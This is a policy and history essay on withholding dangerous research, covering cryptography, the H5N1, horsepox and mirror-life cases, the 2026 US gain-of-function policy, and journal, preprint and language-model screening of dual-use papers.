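Governments did most serious cryptography until the mid-1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT devised a practical version. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that open research would make foreign messages harder to read.

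In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing copies of its paper while lawyers reviewed the issue, and later resumed. The government also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but lifted it after he protested. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to restrain academic publication would be unconstitutional.

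The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, called for a dialogue with researchers, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could request changes, but authors and journals could refuse them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he considered even voluntary restraints unnecessary and harmful to research.

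Some authors took part, but the scheme could not stop someone else with a copy of a paper from releasing it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. But a reviewer who already had a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it on the internet.

British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997. American academics found the same ideas within a few years anyway, and their published methods now protect online banking and shopping.

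Meanwhile, the Defense Department was trying to restrict other unclassified research. In 1982, its officials forced the withdrawal of about 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academies committee examined the problem that year and, according to the National Academies' 2025 workshop summary, preferred seeking security through openly demonstrated achievement rather than secrecy.

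President Reagan made a similar principle policy on 21 September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists normally publish. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify them. The funding agency is supposed to consider classification before it awards the money. Officials may not restrict the reporting of unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

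Unlike the European rule, the directive names a decision-maker and a formal procedure, but it offers little between full publication and classification. Classification suits a weapons design that only cleared staff need to see, but it would work badly for the virologists' list, because vaccine makers and farm laboratories around the world need the list and most of their staff have no American security clearance. The directive also does not cover research funded by other governments or private companies.

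### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

The dispute over mutant bird flu was about whether to publish unclassified research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, had each made an H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Natural H5N1 did not spread easily between people, but estimates put its death rate in known human cases at about 60%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

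Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. The editor of *Science* was willing to cooperate if the government created a way for legitimate researchers to obtain the missing details. Many flu scientists objected that the people monitoring outbreaks needed those details.

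Nobody found a workable way to share the withheld details. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, concluded that redaction was impractical and favoured full publication after a delay. In late March the advisory board reconsidered, after receiving revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits, and this time supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised version of Fouchier's paper made clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publication, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result.

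*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence under European law to send his manuscript to an American journal, because it considered this an export of dual-use technology. Fouchier argued that the law exempts basic scientific research and at first said he would send the paper without a licence, but he eventually applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

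Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement, but a Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work. A government that invokes this law can stop a paper from going abroad, but the Dutch government only delayed this one.

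The journals therefore published everything about six months after the board's first recommendation. The controversy affected the experiments for longer. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies of flu, SARS and MERS. That decision also followed unrelated accidents in government laboratories. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying projects they believed the pause covered.

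Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that obstacles to research are one reason scientists know so little about the H5N1 now circulating in cattle and other animals. This is a serious harm, but it comes mainly from limits on doing experiments rather than on publishing results. The two disputed papers have been available in full since 2012.

### The horsepox paper, 2018

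In July 2017 the press reported that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a major danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated and which only two laboratories in the world may officially keep. Evans's success suggested that someone could recreate smallpox without a sample from either laboratory. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, had supported the project.

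Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee for dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then, rejecting the paper could no longer keep the most sensitive fact secret, that the method worked. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about it in 2016, and newspapers had covered it for months.

Evans argued that he had only confirmed what experts should have expected, since another team had made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. He also thought governments needed a demonstration before they would take the threat seriously. Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, replied that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that there was little demand for another. They thought the paper made smallpox easier to recreate and had little benefit.

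The critics also objected to how the decision was made. Local officials had approved the project, but critics doubted that they had considered its implications for smallpox. The American rules for federally funded research did not cover privately funded work in Canada, and no international body had the authority to intervene. That left the journals, each of which could refuse the paper but could not stop Evans from submitting it elsewhere. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because only one journal had to accept the paper for it to be published. Many critics wanted a national or international review before such work begins, because by the time an editor sees the manuscript, the scientists already have the result and their colleagues usually know about it.

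### Mirror life, from 2024

Many molecules in living things have two possible mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms use the same form of protein building blocks, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators to control it. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. They estimated that nobody would be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years.

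Some of the scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one and stopped because of the risks. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

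The group wanted to prevent the research and had no finished result to withhold. The warning was itself an information hazard, because it could draw the attention of someone who wanted a biological weapon. Approaching funders and laboratories privately would have required the group to identify everyone who might attempt the work, then or years later, and outside experts could not have checked whether the danger was real. Because the project was so far off, the warning was of little use to an attacker and left funders plenty of time to act.

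Some researchers replied that the danger was speculative and that restrictions could spread to harmless work on mirror molecules. The argument continued at public conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Restraint has been easy so far because nobody has had to give up a result that was within reach. It will be harder if mirror bacteria become feasible and a laboratory believes its rivals are close to making them.

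### Timing, numbers and legal power

| Case | When the decision came | Who held the knowledge | Legal power to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | After the discovery of fission, before anyone knew how to build a bomb | A few laboratories in several countries | None used; the American embargo was voluntary |
| Cryptography | After the first papers had circulated | Several university groups and, secretly, the British government | Secrecy orders on patents; classification of federally funded work; doubtful powers over other papers |
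| H5N1 | After the experiments, when journals had the papers | Two teams, their colleagues and reviewers | Only advice in the US; an export licence in the Netherlands |
| Horsepox | After the experiment and the press coverage | One team, using largely familiar methods | No one used any |
| Mirror life | At least ten years before it was feasible | Nobody | None; the scientists appealed to researchers and funders |

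Scientists who acted early had more options. By the time officials considered the H5N1 papers, they could only argue about how much to delete from finished manuscripts. But early warnings are also easy to dismiss, as Szilard found in 1935. The mirror-life group also warned early but was received much better, probably in part because it included well-known scientists, some of whom had an interest in doing the research. Szilard had been nearly alone, and Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the secrecy plan more believable to the French.

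Whether withholding worked depended less on the number of groups than on whether they all used the same journals. Joliot could defeat the 1939 plan to withhold fission results because he published in *Nature* and nobody in New York had authority over him. In 1940 more people were working on fission, but nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and the other countries with advanced programmes were mostly at war and withholding their own results. No editor had comparable control over cryptography papers by 1989, when anyone could post a paper online.

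Legal power made little difference to what reached the public. The Dutch government had a legal requirement to enforce but still approved the export. Breit's committee withheld papers for years without any legal authority. Its success depended on a war that most of Breit's colleagues wanted to help win. The H5N1 dispute involved no such shared enemy, and the scientists who disagreed with the advisory board thought that publishing would save lives.

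### What the cases cannot prove

These five cases became famous because someone objected in public or a government later opened its files. If a team quietly decides not to submit a paper and nobody else finds the result, historians have nothing to study. Such decisions may be common or very rare. More than 5,000 American inventions are under secrecy orders, which suggests how much can stay hidden, though many come from military work and have little to do with university science. A list of well-known disputes will therefore make withholding look less successful than it is.

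The cases also provide little evidence about whether publication was safe. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the H5N1 or horsepox papers in an attack, but this is only weak reassurance because such attacks would be rare. Suppose publishing the H5N1 papers had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, an alarming risk for a possible pandemic. There would still be about an 87% chance of seeing no attack in the 14 years since.

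The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. The American fission embargo was voluntary, covered a small field and began as France was falling to Germany. Any of these might explain why it held, and no other case combines all three.

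## How are risky biology projects reviewed before they begin?

When the H5N1 manuscripts reached journal editors in 2011, the viruses already existed and could have escaped from the laboratory whatever the editors decided. A funder reading a proposal is in a much better position, because there is no result to leak and no virus to escape, and the scientists still need the money. But reviewers at that stage have to judge an experiment without knowing what it will find. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the American rules on enhanced pathogens to the publication of the H5N1 papers in 2012.

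The US government issued policies on dual-use research of concern in 2012 and 2014, and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. In May 2024 it combined them into one policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier draft. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times that the new policy was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus.

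On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. In the meantime, as Kuiken (2025) explained to Congress, older policies still governed the research. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and became public on 28 July.

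### The scientists' own assessment

Suppose the virologists have not yet made their list of mutations and want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to pay for the work. Before they apply, the lead scientist must decide whether the project counts as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and confirm the answer in writing. The government will not fund research in this category. It covers any work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. In general terms, the outcomes are:

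- making the agent more harmful
- weakening people's immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy applies to any agent that can harm a living thing. Leaving a dangerous microbe off a list no longer exempts it from review, but biologists who work on ordinary microbes now have to check their projects too.

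The virologists' answer depends on how they plan to find the mutations. If they put the mutations into a live virus that already causes severe disease, they are trying to change which species it infects, and NIH can't fund that. They could instead make the virus's surface protein on its own and test whether it sticks to human cells. The policy counts part of a microbe as an agent only if that part can cause harm, so this version appears to fall outside the policy entirely, even though it could produce much the same list of mutations.

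The policy does cover this kind of danger, but only in research with an agent. Scientists must consider "informational" risks, and the definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard.

### "Dangerous" and "potential"

The virologists could also put the mutations into a weakened laboratory strain. The result would probably be harmless, but they couldn't be certain. Such cases fall into the policy's second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after a review.

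A project has this potential if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy does not define the "substantial risk" that puts a project in the prohibited category. If experts gave the weakened strain a 5% chance of becoming more transmissible, most people would call that non-trivial. If it also counted as substantial, the project would be banned instead of reviewed. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), a law firm advises institutions to develop defensible procedures for deciding when a risk is substantial.

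Scientists must also change their experiments so that no dangerous research takes place, and the reviewers only check that they have. They do not approve dangerous experiments, even with good safeguards. However, according to a footnote, the benefits of research on vaccines and treatments "should be weighed against" the harm to society. The virologists could therefore argue that their project's value to vaccine makers keeps it out of the prohibited category, but the text does not indicate how much that argument should count.

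### From the university to the review body

If the lead scientist thinks the project may be dangerous, the university's review committee must help with an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application goes in. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The government encourages but doesn't require universities to include someone from the local community. A separate official certifies every application under penalty of law.

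Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against this kind of research, thinks universities used to countersign risky proposals to get the overhead funding that comes with grants. He expects the new official to make it harder for a university to be unaware of what its laboratories are doing. That seems right, although the official still works for the university that would receive the overhead funding.

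NIH then checks the scientists' declaration and looks for risks they missed. If it is seriously considering the proposal, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. For the virologists, the plan might replace one of the experiments, limit who can enter the laboratory and protect the sequence data from hackers.

In the last step, which is new, NIH sends these documents to an independent review body that serves all federal funders. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, but officials can ask for a review within 30 days in a declared emergency or if the work is critical to national security. Its members include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. Intelligence agencies can contribute information.

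NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer review their own projects. This is an improvement, though calling the review body "independent" and "third-party" overstates its separation from the funders. The funding agencies set it up, and some of its members will be government officials. It also makes only a recommendation, and the policy doesn't specify whether an agency may overrule it.

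If the virologists get their grant, the university committee reviews the project at least once a year. If the work ever looks like it may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Scientists who fail "to recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. The government may treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the whole institution. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a false certification could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained by deception. The review body may audit up to a quarter of all "no" declarations each year. Most wrong answers will therefore never be audited, so the system depends on scientists being honest or afraid of the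 penalties.

### Computers, mirror organisms, foreign partners and private money

| Kind of work | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Designing a new agent on a computer only | Allowed, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved |
| Making an agent designed on a computer | Same rules as any other laboratory project |
| Creating a mirror organism | No federal funding |
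| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or by an institution or person of concern outside the US | No federal funding |
| Potentially threatening research in another country with inadequate oversight | Federal funding only after a risk assessment |
| Privately funded dangerous work at an institution with federal life-science funding | No ban, but the institution must identify it and report it every year |
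| Privately funded dangerous work elsewhere | No ban; the government encourages equivalent review |

The exemption for computational work makes sense if laboratory work is the hard part of making a pathogen. That is broadly true for beginners, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggested, but much less so for trained biologists. Under this policy, a federally funded team could design a dangerous virus on a computer as long as it didn't propose to make the virus. A White House group will monitor research that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter a month earlier asking Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. Screening would catch some dangerous designs when somebody tried to order the DNA.

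The ban on mirror organisms appears only in a footnote, but it is stricter than the scientists who warned about these organisms in 2024 had recommended, because it makes no exception for work shown to be safe. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*, reports that some scientists consider a ban premature.

The rule on countries of concern restricts research partners rather than results, and has little to do with dangerous experiments. It would stop the government from funding even a harmless study of wheat in one of those countries. *Science* gives China as an example, and the policy gave officials 120 days to draw up the lists. The rule belongs with the research security measures that Biggs criticises.

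Private funding is the largest gap. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation, and an interagency group will consider what form it might take. A repeat of the horsepox project would still fall outside the American rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists extending oversight to some privately funded research as one option for Congress, and describes a 2024 bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would have created a review board.

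### Does the policy control publication?

The policy barely controls publication and doesn't require anyone to ask permission to publish. If a journal tells authors to identify such research in their cover letter, they must describe the precautions they took, any conditions the funder imposed on sharing information, and the status of the university's review. The policy suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures and that editors "could consider" stricter review for these papers. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication.

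President Reagan's 1985 directive against restricting reports of unclassified research may help to explain such mild wording, although the policy doesn't mention it.

There are two partial exceptions. First, the plan for reducing a project's risks can include telling journals about the work before submitting a paper, and "other information sharing management". Scientists must follow this plan as a condition of the grant, so reviewers could use it to influence what the scientists publish. Second, institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of life-science research. That could cover a great deal, but the policy doesn't say who decides or how.

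The virologists' choice of method would therefore affect what they can publish. If they use the weakened strain, the reviewers can set conditions on how they share the list. There will probably be no conditions if they use only the surface protein, even though the list could be just as useful to an attacker.

### Is the ban too broad?

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, he compares the care the policy requires to the care Fermi took before the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. According to the article, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up Chicago.

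The comparison with Fermi is not very convincing, because he had spent years measuring how neutrons behave and had equations to put the measurements into, whereas virologists have no equation for how a mutation will affect a virus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. She believes the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

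The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the seven categories are too broad and that the line between dangerous and potential research is unclear. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend money on facilities and training to make the work safe, rather than risk prohibiting research that prevents disease.

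Wain-Hobson dismisses these complaints. He points out that most of the categories come from the Fink report, a 2004 National Academies report, so microbiologists have had two decades to get used to them. He also sees no reason why NIH would want to discourage research that it pays for. But the Fink report proposed its categories as a way to choose experiments for review, and under the new policy the government uses similar ones to decide what it will refuse to fund. A broad category can do far more damage when it leads to a ban, with a possible five-year penalty for failing to notice that the ban applies, than when it leads only to a discussion with a committee.

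Lipsitch's opinion is especially useful because he has argued for stricter controls and liked the 2024 policy. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which excerpts the *Science* story, he thinks the way officials apply the new policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text supports his view, since a cautious university could treat almost any experiment on drug resistance as dangerous, while a relaxed one could decide that very little would cause serious harm to society.

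RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that different reviewers could apply in the same way. It suggests that AI systems might help with the reviews.

### The projects suspended in 2025

NIH's response to the May 2025 order already gives some evidence of how officials apply the definition, because the new policy largely repeats the order's wording. NIH (2025) began applying the order in June 2025. It announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend others.

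*Science* reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspended. It credits *Science*, *Nature* and The Washington Post with breaking the story. It also mentions a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which NIH's deputy director identified another 172 awards for possible suspension. In July 2025, 40 groups, including ASM (2025), wrote to Bhattacharya that the suspensions were holding back work on treatments and tests for infectious diseases.

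Tuberculosis is a strange target for a policy about catastrophic risks. It kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. The tuberculosis projects were probably suspended because drug resistance, a central problem in treating the disease, is one of the seven outcomes. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen. The requirement that the research could seriously harm society evidently failed to exclude most of these projects, as it should have.

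In the government's defence, 40 projects are a very small share of the tens of thousands that NIH supports, and officials made these decisions before an independent body existed to check them. If that body clears most of the tuberculosis projects, the new system will have corrected a mistake; otherwise, Gronvall's fear of a chilling effect will look much more justified.

Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects will stay suspended until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the body and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. By early December no such guidance was easy to find, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentioned none when it described the policy in a newsletter of 17 November. This doesn't prove the agencies missed the deadline. Another passage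 in the policy allows departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for their own guidance.

### Germany, the WHO and the European Union

Germany relies much more on advice. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of basic research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that universities and institutes set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. A scientist who sees a risk of misuse can ask the committee for an opinion. The committees consider all subjects, so they can review a computer model or protein study that the American policy would not cover. But they have no statutory power to stop a project, and the German constitution protects freedom of research. Also in 2014, the German Ethics Council proposed binding rules for the most dangerous biological work, but no such law followed. The system works well for scientists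 who recognise a danger and want help, but does little to constrain others.

In 2022, the World Health Organization published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse, and advises governments, funders, institutions and publishers. Countries are not required to follow it. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, described the framework as a reminder that many countries still lack both awareness of the problem and the structures to deal with it. These gaps matter for the American policy because officials must judge whether a foreign partner's oversight is adequate. If the partner's country has no oversight system, the partner's institution must show that it can meet American standards by itself.

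In the European Union, applicants to Horizon Europe complete an ethics self-assessment that asks about possible misuse of the results. Experts can examine proposals that raise serious concerns and attach conditions to the grant. As in the United States, this review covers only projects that seek the funder's money. Export control law also applies to private companies, and can require a licence to send dual-use technology outside the EU, even by email. It exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research. Fouchier claimed the basic research exemption for his H5N1 paper. Because export control applies when someone sends the information abroad, this check can come after the experiment is over.

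## Can journals and preprint servers catch dangerous papers?

If the virologists made their list of mutations using only the virus's surface protein, the project may not have required a review for misuse by anyone outside their laboratory. The first outsiders to consider the danger could then be the journal's editors. They can read the results, while a funder reviewing a proposal can't. But editors can only keep the list out of their own journal, and the virologists may already have posted it online.

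### What editors agreed in 2003

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents altered the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many of the mice it infected, including immunised ones, and some people feared that the same technique would work on smallpox. The anthrax letters sent in the United States later that year made the worry more urgent. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes how 32 journal editors, most of them in America, responded with voluntary guidelines in early 2003. Under these guidelines, an editor should ask for changes to a paper, or reject it, if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits".

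According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the editors also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These two aims conflict because the details another laboratory needs to check a result are often the ones an attacker would need. Rappert notes that such initiatives gave little indication of how to weigh harms against benefits in practice.

### The path of a flagged manuscript

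A journal can start by asking authors to declare any dual-use risk. Between 2017 and 2019, several journals tested a reporting form with a free-text box about dual-use oversight. Sharma, Singh and colleagues object in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) that the form relied entirely on the authors and had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risk.

Authors can't declare a risk they don't recognise. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan was an early member of the board that advised on the H5N1 papers. He told the National Academies' 2025 workshop that he hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined. His remarks appear in *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), a chapter of the workshop's proceedings.

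An editor then reads the manuscript, and some journals ask their peer reviewers to look out for dual-use risks too. If anyone raises a concern, the next step depends on the publisher:

- Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to take expert advice or to require a separate peer review that considers only the risk of misuse.
- ASM, the microbiologists' society, has a committee of experts from different backgrounds, set up after the H5N1 dispute, that discusses flagged papers in depth.
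- *Science* handles each case individually, and its editors usually consult several experts when a decision is close. Valda Vinson of *Science* admitted at the workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution", as the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records.

An editor can publish the paper as it is, ask for revisions, withhold part of it or reject it. Full publication is by far the most common outcome for the well-known gain-of-function papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* reports that editors usually asked the authors for more information about their safety and security precautions, and often printed an editorial explaining why the research was useful. These revisions may reassure readers, but they don't make the paper less useful to an attacker.

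Journals have occasionally withheld parts of papers or rejected them over security concerns. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in 2014, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* withheld key gene sequences from two papers on a new botulinum toxin after its editors consulted the papers' authors and several US government agencies. It also mentions a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax for security reasons.

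### Few flags and hardly any refusals

The published counts of papers flagged for dual-use concerns are old and very low. After adopting the 2003 guidelines, ASM's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review, about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. Rappert collected both figures. Imperiale said in 2025 that ASM had still not rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, although it had asked authors to make changes.

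Most other journals probably had no system. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 had a written dual-use policy and about 9 had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

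These figures could mean that dangerous papers are very rare or that editors seldom notice them, and there is some reason to suspect the second. The US government spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work that should raise concern, and Rappert finds it remarkable that reviewers flagged so little. The Fink report's categories include drug resistance and changes in the species a microbe can infect, which are ordinary subjects in microbiology. Editors who applied those categories literally would surely have flagged more than 28 papers in 74,000. The editors seem to have relied on their own sense of what was alarming, and Imperiale thinks that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are.

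Imperiale also thinks publication is "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work, partly because authors can try other journals, as the horsepox team did. He would rather have scientists trained to recognise the risks before they begin.

### How preprints weaken the checkpoint

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Preprints speed up research, which was valuable during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Smith and Sandbrink (2022) argue in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that preprints may remove whatever gatekeeping role journals had. If a journal's security reviewers recommend deleting a table that has already been online for months, deleting it achieves very little.

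Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers checked papers in some way before posting them. The two main servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, do an initial check and then send the paper to volunteers. bioRxiv (2022) uses heads of research groups, while medRxiv (2022) uses clinicians and other health professionals. The volunteers consider whether the paper is the right kind of research and whether posting it could harm the public. If they have doubts, staff discuss the paper and may consult the server's founders or outside advisers.

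Harm to the public is a much broader category than misuse by an attacker. For example, bioRxiv lists a conclusion that might scare people as one reason to discuss a paper further. But bioRxiv and medRxiv have both said that they look for security risks too, and medRxiv specifically mentions dual-use research of concern. Figures on how many papers either server has refused for this reason are hard to find.

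Preprint servers have also differed in their standards. According to Smith and Sandbrink, medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but made an exception for the COVID-19 virus so that knowledge about new variants would spread quickly. They found several papers on bioRxiv about engineering viruses, which suggested that its standard was fairly permissive. arXiv, which is used mainly by physicists and computer scientists but also accepts quantitative biology, had a moderation policy that didn't mention security or dual-use research. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv had rejected it over public health concerns.

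Authors lose little by switching preprint servers, because servers don't confer prestige the way leading journals do. Smith and Sandbrink point out that there are only a few major servers, so if one flagged a paper, the others could agree not to post it until it had passed peer review. A forum post, *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that the two servers and arXiv "already communicate regularly".

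An agreement like this couldn't stop the virologists from putting their list on a personal website. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that many people who build AI tools for biology don't care about publications and just post their work online. Still, most scientists with a risky result want credit for it and don't want to help an attacker. A delay and an explanation from the server might make them reconsider.

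The servers would also need people who can recognise a dangerous paper. Sever told the workshop that screening needs more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about".

### Screening 52,000 preprints by machine

Sharma and colleagues tested whether software could do some of this work. Their study, which they describe as ongoing and have released as a preprint, began with 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only their titles and abstracts.

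A word filter first searched for the names of dangerous microbes, toxins and chemicals, along with technical and policy terms. It kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The team then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The other five, which the team devised, covered practical details such as production methods. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

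GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23%). Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a practical-detail criterion, and 13 reached it on all three kinds. GPT-4.1 screened only papers that a word filter had already picked out of the 52,000 preprints, so 23% is the rate among filtered papers. If the other 1,361 filtered papers were similar, the method would flag about 548 in total, or 1% of the preprints.

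A flag is also weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. Research can meet one of the pandemic criteria just by involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people, even if the study is harmless. The model's instructions included a worked example about a study comparing how H5N1 viruses from a person, a cow and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. The example gave this study 3 out of 5 for "enhancement", although the study's title doesn't suggest that anyone enhanced a virus. Sharma and colleagues state that they don't consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent.

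### How well did the team check the labels?

For comparison, the team gave the models 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had excluded and 500 random arXiv papers. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, far below those of the papers the filter had selected. This shows that the models can distinguish a paper about a dangerous microbe from one about something else, but not that they can tell a dangerous flu paper from a harmless one, as a preprint server would need them to do.

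The comparison also can't rule out missed papers. Even if none of the 500 excluded bioRxiv papers in the comparison was dangerous, the rate among all the excluded papers could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 300 papers missed by the word filter. Other missed papers might have harmless abstracts but dangerous methods sections.

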